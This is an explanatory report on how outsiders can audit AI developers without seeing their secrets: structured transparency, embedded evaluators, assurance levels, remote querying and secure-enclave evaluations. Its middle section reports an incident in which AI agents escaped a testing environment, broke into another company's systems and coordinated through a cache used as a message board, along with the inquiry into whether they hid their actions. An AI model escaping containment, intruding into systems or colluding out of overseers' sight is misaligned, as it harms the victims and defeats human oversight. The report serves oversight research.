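# Who pays for confidential monitoring and structured transparency in AI oversight

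## What are confidential monitoring and structured transparency?

Confidential monitoring and structured transparency are ways for an outsider to check what an organisation does without reading its files. In AI oversight, the organisation is usually a company that develops large AI models, and the outsider may be an auditor, a customer, a regulator or even a rival. The outsider needs information to judge whether the company's safety claims are true, but much of that information is sensitive because it contains trade secrets, users' private conversations, or details of the company's defences that would help an attacker.

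Developers have reason to be cautious about giving outsiders access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that even outsiders who can only send a model questions and read its answers may be able to infer how it works, extract parts of its training data or train an imitation of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to work covertly against its developers. It accepts that a developer may withhold internal infrastructure layouts, sensitive monitoring methods and proprietary test material, provided the developer explains the gaps.

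The *International AI Safety Report 2026* grants that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure, but adds that low transparency makes it harder for researchers and policymakers to study the models. An evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase that *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) takes from Smith, McKenzie and Jones. Publishing everything would not solve the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes an expert. The secrets are also hard to separate from the safety information. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that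 what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

### Structured transparency and its five components

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) gave this problem a general vocabulary in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They define a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, set in advance, about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may do with it afterwards. In other words, the parties agree which questions will be answered, and they learn only the answers.

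The aim is much older than computers. A secret ballot reveals the result of an election without revealing how anyone voted. A bomb-sniffing dog can check a suitcase for explosives without anyone learning what else is in it. Privacy-enhancing technologies are newer, and allow computation on data without exposing the data. One example is the secure enclave, a protected area of a processor. Trask and colleagues discuss how to achieve a given flow of information and leave others to judge whether that flow is good. They acknowledge that somebody could use the same tools to run a perfectly private system for manipulating people.

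Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 99 in 100 requests for help with breaking into computer systems. An outside evaluator has written 1,000 such requests and keeps them secret so that nobody can train the model to pass. The agreed question is whether the model that customers use refuses at least 990 of them. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) examines outside scrutiny of advanced models in this way, component by component.

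Input privacy means that a party can process information without being able to see it. Here it lets the evaluator run requests through the model without obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and without the developer reading the requests.

Output privacy means that whoever receives an answer cannot use it to work out the secrets behind it. The figure "993 refusals" reveals little on its own, but a list of the seven requests that got through would help someone defeat the developer's safeguards. An evaluator who could reword and resend requests without limit might also work out what the safeguards block from the refusals alone. One remedy is a fixed limit on the number of questions, which Eric Drexler's essay *Security without Dystopia* calls a "query budget". Another is differential privacy, a family of statistical methods that strictly limit the chance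 that someone could reconstruct a given piece of the input.

Input verification checks where the information comes from. The evaluator needs evidence that the model under test is the one customers use, since a developer could substitute a more cautious version for the test. Output verification checks how the result was produced from that information. The evaluator needs proof that the figure of 993 came from running all 1,000 requests through the agreed scoring program, and that the developer did not alter the code.

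Finally, flow governance concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement. Running a second round of tests, or releasing the seven failures to a regulator, might require the developer, the evaluator and some third body to consent. Trask and colleagues compare this to a safety-deposit box that opens only with several keys.

Privacy and verification conflict because the simplest way to convince the evaluator that it has the right model is to let it look inside the model, which the developer wants to avoid. Trask and colleagues think that newer cryptographic tools ease this conflict considerably, because they can prove one attribute of the data while hiding the rest. They also conceded in 2020 that the field lacked the general-purpose software it would need for widespread use, and Bluemke and colleagues repeated that sentence unchanged in 2023.

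People already build rough versions of such an arrangement by hand. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises preparing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered only seven questions that the parties had agreed beforehand, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The fixed questions and redaction gave OpenAI considerable output privacy. Verification was weaker because the investigators could not check the records against that model's behaviour by asking it their own questions, and readers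 depend on METR's statement that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the report.

### Copying, bundling and recursive oversight

Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty of ordinary information sharing to three problems. One, the copy problem, is that people lose technical control of information once they hand it over. Once the evaluator in the example holds the weights, the developer can rely only on contracts, law and reputation to prevent misuse. Trask and colleagues admit that no tool fully solves this problem, but a tool can make handing over a copy unnecessary.

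The bundling problem is that people can rarely share one fact without sharing others, either because the facts come together or because nobody would believe the one fact alone. A driving licence proves its holder's age, but a barman would not accept a birth date cut out of the card. The developer in the example could announce only the figure of 993, but outsiders would have little reason to believe it. To make the figure credible by ordinary means, the developer would have to show test logs, records of model versions and perhaps the code of its safeguards. Real evaluations can involve a very large bundle of information. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators that may give assessors access to unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens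 AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A trusted third party who sees everything and reports only the conclusion would avoid both difficulties, but would create a problem of recursive oversight, because that party could also misuse the information and someone would have to watch it too. AI companies fear that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals, people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but they would also make evaluators look less independent and shrink an already small pool of experts. This is a reason to want tools that let a checker reach a conclusion without holding the secrets.

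Bluemke and colleagues add an "edit problem", in which whoever stores a piece of information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. This matters a great deal for AI because a score of 993 applies to only one version of a model. If the developer adjusts the model the following week, the score may not apply to the version customers are using. A single test, however well protected, is therefore not enough, and the model also has to be checked over time.

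### Forethought's two mechanisms

Confidential monitoring means checking over time without the checker seeing or keeping the underlying records. The term comes from Forethought, a research group that published a series of proposals for tools that near-term AI could make possible. The series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), describes confidential monitoring systems as trusted intermediaries that enable deals that depend on highly sensitive information. It separately lists structured transparency for democratic accountability, as a way for people to hold institutions to account in detail without compromising sensitive information.

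Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gives the fuller account of both ideas, which differ in who wants the check. Confidential monitoring is for willing parties who verify each other. When one organisation wants to make a credible statement to another, the two jointly hire an AI auditor to answer agreed questions. Structured transparency for democratic oversight makes an institution answerable to the public, whether or not the institution likes it. Forethought expects the more ambitious forms to need new legislation and some institutions to resist. Suppose a bank will buy the model in the example only if the developer keeps its refusal rate above 99 per cent, and the developer agrees to regular checks to win the contract. The two would be using confidential monitoring. A legislature that ordered the same checks and had the results published would be using structured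 transparency for democratic oversight.

A developer that agrees to monitoring may still have a strong incentive to falsify its records. Forethought therefore says that confidential monitoring has to work even when institutions actively manipulate their data, which is one reason it considers such monitoring technologically difficult.

The names can be confusing because "structured transparency" is also the older and broader term. Drexler proposed it, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, and he uses it for almost any deliberate control on the flow of information. His examples in *Security without Dystopia* range from census statistics to the agreements that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites, with limits on how often inspectors came and what they could examine. Forethought's essay places both of its mechanisms under Drexler's term in a footnote.

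Neither mechanism was designed mainly for AI companies. Forethought suggests legal audits, financial audits and supply chains as early uses of confidential monitoring, but calls these "low-confidence guesses". Its starting points for democratic oversight include checks on government agencies' public statements and on the documents those agencies withhold. Both ideas extend naturally to AI developers, but the balance of costs and benefits may not be the same for a company with a few direct competitors and products that affect millions of people as it is for a supply chain.

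### The funding claim

Forethought sees clear commercial incentives to adopt several of the other tools in its essay, such as faster negotiation and cheaper arbitration, but it is more doubtful about confidential monitoring and structured transparency. It says these are less accessible with current models and "may require large upfront investments", while many of their benefits are spread widely. Forethought therefore thinks it "less likely that commercial incentives alone will be enough" and sees a stronger case for philanthropic and government funding. It makes this argument in two sentences, without cost figures or an estimate of the benefits, so the claim is best treated as a hypothesis with three parts, any of which could be wrong even if the others are right.

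Upfront cost is what somebody must spend before the first use, and marginal cost is what each further use adds. For the 1,000-request test, building and checking the software is an upfront cost, while the computing time and staff hours for testing one more model are marginal. A high upfront cost does not by itself keep investors away, since software companies routinely spend heavily before their first sale and earn the money back over many sales. AI oversight may also have to cover less of the upfront cost if other uses share it. Bluemke and colleagues expect large overlaps in the software that different forms of AI governance need. They point to PySyft, a library that programmers first wrote for training models on scattered data, and that a project involving Twitter, Microsoft and three governments chose for auditing recommendation systems. But they also want the shared infrastructure to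 rest on open protocols that no company owns, and a builder who does not own the result will find it harder to recover the investment.

A different problem arises when the benefits are spread widely, because some parties can free ride, which means enjoying a benefit while someone else pays for it. If the evaluator publishes the figure of 993, customers, insurers, competitors and ordinary citizens can all rely on it without contributing. The published figure is a public good, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily exclude those who do not pay.

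Forethought's funding claim covers both mechanisms, but they probably differ in whether they produce a public good. A published finding is close to a pure public good, while a confidential report that only the developer and the bank receive is not, because the two can keep it to themselves and split the cost. At least one party to the deal has a private reason to pay, although the wider public also gains if the monitoring makes the developer more careful.

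Whether commercial incentives fall short depends on how these quantities compare. Let *F* be the upfront cost, *c* the marginal cost and *n* the number of uses, so that the whole bill is *F* + *cn*. Let *B* be the total benefit to everyone and *b* the part that a single payer can keep. Society gains from the tool when *B* exceeds the bill, but a payer who looks only to its own interest will go ahead only when *b* does. Forethought's worry applies to the cases in between:

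*b* < *F* + *cn* < *B*

A tool is outside that range if *b* is at least as large as *F*, however large *F* is and however wide the gap between *B* and *b*. The words "less likely" in the claim leave room for some tools to find private buyers, and "alone" leaves room for commercial incentives to work in combination with something else. For instance, a law that made regular audits a condition of selling AI models would raise *b* for every developer without changing the technology.

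## How do outside auditors get access today?

Most outside checks of AI models use no special privacy technology. Auditors send the model questions through its public interface, sign non-disclosure agreements, read documents on the company's premises or interview its staff. In Forethought's argument, the benefit *B* of a privacy tool is only what it adds to these methods. If an auditor could reach the same finding by spending a week in a guarded room, *B* would be small, however well the tool worked.

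### Ordinary methods of access

The simplest method is to use the model as customers do. An API, or application programming interface, lets the auditor's software send requests and collect the answers in bulk. This is black-box access, meaning the auditor sees only the outputs. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, which they consider valuable but insufficient. Public material seldom shows the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable result.

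Deeper access requires a contract. Companies in many industries already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems, and Brundage and colleagues think AI companies can use the same arrangements. A company might let a few members of the audit team see its most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, while the others work from their colleagues' conclusions. Interviews can cover what documents leave out, such as who decides whether a model is safe to release. All of this relies on supervision and the threat of a lawsuit, so the copy problem remains, because auditors still know what they have read.

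Embedded evaluators work inside the company and get much deeper access than ordinary outside testers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists controls that could make this safer for the developer, including company-managed devices, session time limits, personnel vetting, escorts and activity logs. It also warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. The developer and evaluator should therefore agree in advance on access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to restrict access just as the evaluator starts following up a worrying finding, although nobody can anticipate every kind of access a review will need.

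Developers currently have more bargaining power than outside auditors when negotiating access. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's internal ones, for use "where appropriate".

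The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set minimum standards for evaluators' working conditions, which largely depend on their contracts. Its standard is AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations"; *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites a version updated in December 2025. A common minimum is useful because an evaluator who holds out alone for better terms may lose the work to a less demanding competitor. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement for much the same reason, to stop companies shopping around for a favourable auditor.

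The length of access also matters, because an evaluator that needs the developer to renew its access has a reason to soften its criticism. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends that joint tests have written, multi-year access terms that all participants can see, and that each participant receive model access and computing power directly. It applies these conditions to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents. Kenya got access through the exercise itself, and the public record does not show how long that access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

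In a conventional audit, the auditor can give the full report to the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator, and publish a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues recommend this tiered approach, and want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically if one of them fails. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to state which risk they are testing for and what kind of user they have in mind. For instance, a refusal rate measured on amateurs' requests may be a poor predictor of how the model would respond to a specialist.

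### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels differ in how much the auditor accepts from the company without verification and how much of the company the auditor examines.

They describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In the earlier example, the auditor could report that a model refused 993 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but would be assuming that the developer had supplied the model that customers use.

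At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. They might also ask about models that staff use but customers never see. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At higher levels, auditors assume less and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, such as swapping in a more cautious model for the test.

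If this scale is right, ordinary contracts and site visits can support the first level and probably much of the second, and expensive new tools are justified mostly at the higher levels. Brundage and colleagues ask philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to pay for research and pilots that would make the top two levels feasible and affordable, so they do not expect auditors to fund the development of these methods from their fees. The levels are still a proposal, and several of its many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits.

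### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The access terms for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in are unusually well documented. OpenAI (2026) announced in advance that the investigators would publish the terms of their engagement, and the investigators' report confirms the figures that Goyal and colleagues gave for it. Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The agreement of 29 July 2026 provided for two days on OpenAI's premises. After the investigators raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits.

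The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The report could therefore establish very little about whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, though it could cover the agents' conduct in detail.

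Within that scope, OpenAI was generous with data and computing power. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from a cache that the agents had turned into a message board. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute.

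Access to the models was much narrower. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and said even its own researchers could not use it. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote in his August 2026 summary of the findings that this model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The team could request records from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems directly.

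The investigators tested whether the records were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and added an overlapping set of 1,196 on the third visit. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the message board, tried to trace each one to a transcript, and concluded that the final data covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. The check is sensible and needs no cryptography, but it starts from a copy of the message board that OpenAI supplied, so it cannot prove that OpenAI withheld nothing.

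OpenAI could redact material, but not the broad scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR, which is funded by donations, took no fee. But it acknowledges that the investigators knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

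Even this conventional arrangement was expensive. Three investigators spent six days on site, and the credits alone came to about $22,000 per investigator per day. OpenAI covered the credits, and METR's donors covered the staff. METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR proposes that companies systematically log incidents of this kind and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

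### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, another leading developer, committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic also announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm, that month, according to Goyal and colleagues. OpenAI also has agreements with four outside evaluators. By October, Reuters was reporting a dispute over how much of the findings from independent reviews would become public.

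That dispute matters more than how many evaluators work inside a company. An embedded evaluator who can read everything but publish only what the developer approves may improve the developer's decisions but give customers and the public little new information to rely on. An evaluator who works beside the same staff for months may also become reluctant to criticise them, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with significant access and a larger group of outside auditors with more independence but less access.

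Embedding is also an alternative to privacy technology. A trusted person on the premises can inspect a secret without anyone building software to hide it, which may well be cheaper for a single review. But each new review takes more expert hours, and secrets could still leak to rivals.

### When more queries can replace deeper access

Before paying for a tool that makes deep access safe, a buyer should know whether the audit needs deep access. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They varied access, data and compute together. Access ranged from the audited model's answer alone, through the numerical scores behind the answer, to the hidden layers, which hold the model's intermediate calculations. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the size of the probe, measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted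 during training. They ran each combination 64 times. Where two combinations produced equally good audits, one resource could substitute for another.

| Audit task | Models audited | Data | Probe size in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
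| Detecting lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

The first task used classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as loans to approve or reject. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Enlarging the probe cut its average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, adding queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

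In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues made the fraud hard to spot by choosing a similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

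When the probe had only the model's answers, it stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had. Access to the score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped. Together, the gains from access raised the average to roughly 0.69, which includes auditors with very little data but is still far from reliable detection.

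The third task came closer to the systems that worry regulators. Goyal and colleagues took recorded conversations in which four openly available language models had either told the truth or lied on instruction, and used the probe to classify them. On average, adding the hidden layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.92 with one layer and 100 transcripts, but 0.90 with no hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, so thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

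Results differed between models, which the averages don't show. Given only the reply's text, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. On Mistral's model, extra data could make up for missing access. A rule that set the same level of access for every model would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Deeper access was also much less useful for detecting unfamiliar lies. With full access and all the data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On two models, the score for one new kind was close to chance. When probes had access to hidden layers, more data tended to lower their scores on new kinds slightly, perhaps because they learned features specific to their training examples. An auditor looking for new kinds of deception could therefore pay a lot for deeper access and gain little from it.

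These audits were small and simulated, so their numbers should not go straight into a regulation. The classifiers in the first two tasks worked on invented data with only five input features. The language models were real, but their lies came from a benchmark in which they were mostly instructed to lie. The deepest access tested was to hidden layers, which leaves out the model's weights, training data and the company's logs. Goyal and colleagues cite a separate contest in which a team with weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective while a team with API access did not. Their charts of the trade-offs show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probe's performance, although a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

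The pattern is still useful for deciding when to buy privacy tools. Extra queries can replace deeper access when the question concerns how a model's outputs behave on average and the auditor has good reason to believe that the outputs are genuine. The refusal rate in the earlier example is such a question. If a model truly refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, a random sample of 1,000 requests measures that rate with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of

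√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

and 10,000 requests reduce it to about 0.1 points. No view of the model's insides is necessary. More queries do have a price beyond computing time, since through an ordinary API the developer may be able to read more of the evaluator's secret questions, and the evaluator learns more about what the safeguards block. A tool that hides the questions may be worth buying here, but one that opens up the model's internals would add little.

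For lie detection, most of the benefit came from a single layer of the model, so a developer and an auditor might settle for protected access to that layer, which would be much less work than safely exposing the whole model.

Queries don't help an auditor if the developer substitutes another model's answers. If the answers come from a specially cautious version, for example, even ten thousand refusals would only show how that version behaves. The auditor then needs evidence of which model is running, and a privacy tool is most useful for providing it. An evaluator on the premises could instead watch staff load the model and run the test. The tool has the greatest advantage over that evaluator when the check has to be repeated after every update, or when the developer will not let anyone in.

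## How can a model be tested when neither side shows its secrets?

Most outside tests of a proprietary model put one side's secrets at risk. If the evaluator sends its questions through the developer's API, the developer's computers receive them in plain text. If the developer hands over the weights, it may lose control of its most valuable asset. A double-blind evaluation aims to avoid both risks by keeping the weights hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from the developer. Models with public weights avoid this problem because an evaluator can download them and run the test on its own computers.

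### Why privacy has to run both ways

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*(dev) be the information that the developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*(eval) the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. *P*(eval) and *R*(dev) are the same things with the roles reversed. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

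*P*(dev) ∩ *R*(eval) ≠ ∅ and *P*(eval) ∩ *R*(dev) ≠ ∅

Each side needs at least one piece of information that the other wants to hide. "Information" here covers facts, access to a model, and assurances, such as a guarantee that nobody is recording the test.

The developer's secrets include the model's weights, its architecture (internal structure), its training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Evaluators often need access to some of these. For example, to measure the most harm a model could do, they need a version without safeguards, which the developer has good reason to keep private. Evaluators can also get more precise results from fewer queries if they see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, but those probabilities can also help an attacker work out undisclosed details of the model.

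Evaluators have two main reasons to hide their questions. First, a developer might train on them, by accident or on purpose, and the score would then partly measure memorization. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. Second, some questions are themselves hazardous. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain information that would help a human attacker.

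Evaluators can also have reason to hide their scoring methods from developers. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from signs such as steering wheel position and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing its system and it controls that system.

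The developer needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and keeping secrets safe. The easiest way to check is to watch the test, but that reveals the questions, which the developer rarely needs to read. A tool that gave the developer the same assurance without letting it watch would remove much of the conflict.

Without a privacy tool, evaluators usually rely on a promise. Some developers offer not to retain customers' queries, but Bucknall and colleagues note that an evaluator may have no way to verify this. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private ones. Google takes a more favourable view of such promises. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that no-logging rules and contracts "have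 long kept external test prompts confidential". If that is right, a privacy tool adds fairly little to a routine test and is most useful when a leak would be so damaging that the evaluator would not send its questions on a promise alone.

Secrecy also hinders the evaluator. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more information and access at the outset. The evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would remain more independent.

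Giving a neutral intermediary full access to both sides' secrets would require no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and someone would still have to oversee the intermediary.

### Remote querying

In remote querying, the owner keeps the sensitive material and the auditor sends code to run on it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at Dailymotion, a French video platform. The Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online, organised the trial with OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft.

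Dailymotion first put a dataset on a secure server. For each video, the dataset linked details such as the title and tags to how strongly the company's algorithm recommended it. Dailymotion gave the outside researchers mock data to help them write code. The researchers could not see the real records and had to trust that Dailymotion had supplied genuine and complete ones.

The researchers then submitted their code and explained that they wanted to find out whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion saw everything at this step, including the question, and could have refused it. Its staff had to read the code carefully enough to be sure that the answer would not reveal private records.

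Dailymotion approved the researchers' code, ran it on the real data and sent back only the result. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. They never saw the records, so they had to trust the company to run their code unaltered. OpenMined has proposed later versions that would stop an owner from deleting records or swapping the audited model for another.

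This arrangement protects the model's owner much better than the auditor. If an evaluator used it to run the 1,000 dangerous requests from the earlier example, the developer could read all of them. Bucknall and colleagues criticise an earlier OpenMined proposal because the model's owner had to view and approve all the audit code. They find the same problem in proposals that use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Those proposals hide the model but assume that its owner can see the whole audit.

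Remote querying is better suited to questions that are not secret, such as whether a chatbot's records contain many toxic replies. Beers and Toner report that it spared both sides an extensive legal review. They conclude that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a few trials with willing companies. Both authors also work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an early funder of PySyft. They acknowledge that the owner could veto any question, and suggest that legislation may have to override some refusals.

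### Testing inside a secure enclave

An enclave evaluation puts both sides' secrets where neither side can read them. *Double Blind Evals* introduces the idea with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. One starts an enclave running a short, public program that accepts two numbers, reports whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the enclave is running exactly that program before sending their numbers. In an AI evaluation, the model's weights and the test questions replace the bank balances.

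The check is possible because the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The enclave then signs the full set of hashes, producing a report called a remote attestation. Each party supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

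A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. With a reproducible build, anyone can establish this by compiling the published source code and getting an identical program with the same fingerprint. Parties without the expertise can rely on others to check, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. The lowest layers, inside the processor, are closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

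The software must also keep administrators out, because one who logged in after the enclave had signed the report could change the program and make the report worthless. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems without a keyboard, screen or remote login. While the test runs, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it destroys at the end, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data.

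For a model evaluation, the procedure has five steps.

| Step | What stays hidden | Whom the parties must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides write and approve the code, using mock versions of the model and the questions | The real weights and questions, and any code that a side has redacted | Their own reviewers, to spot code that could leak a secret |
| One side starts the enclave and both check the attestation | Everything, since neither side has sent a secret yet | The chip's manufacturer, and anyone who verifies the report on a party's behalf |
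| Each side sends its secrets through an encrypted channel | The weights from the evaluator, the questions from the developer, and both from the cloud operator | The manufacturer and the cloud operator, not to collude |
| The enclave runs the test | The same secrets, and the model's intermediate calculations | The developer, to have sent the agreed model |
| The enclave releases the agreed output and shuts down | Everything except that output, which may go to one side or both | Whoever receives the output, to use it as agreed |

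The side that starts the enclave gains one special power, which is to switch it off.

Approving the code is harder than it was for the millionaires, who could both read the whole program. A developer's inference code, the software that runs its model, may also contain trade secrets. But if the evaluator cannot read the code, it has to worry that the code might copy its questions and send them out. OpenMined's answer is to let the developer black out the secret parts, provided they use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot send anything out, without learning how the developer combined the permitted operations. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring method in the same way.

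The hardware has limits too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that enclaves are designed to resist software attacks, even by someone who controls the rest of the machine. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. It is therefore sensible for a developer with very valuable weights to use an enclave alongside contracts and ordinary security, but risky to use one in place of them.

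### The 2024 trial with public stand-ins

OpenMined first tried the method across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which was essentially a rehearsal. It used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the Institute's confidential tests. Each organisation kept its material on its own servers until the parties had approved the code. The test then ran in Microsoft's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protected computing.

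Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 per cent. Beers and Toner instead say that the evaluation in the same trial took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave, and neither account explains the discrepancy. Participants also found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and they wanted a simple sign that the system was secure, like the padlock in a web browser.

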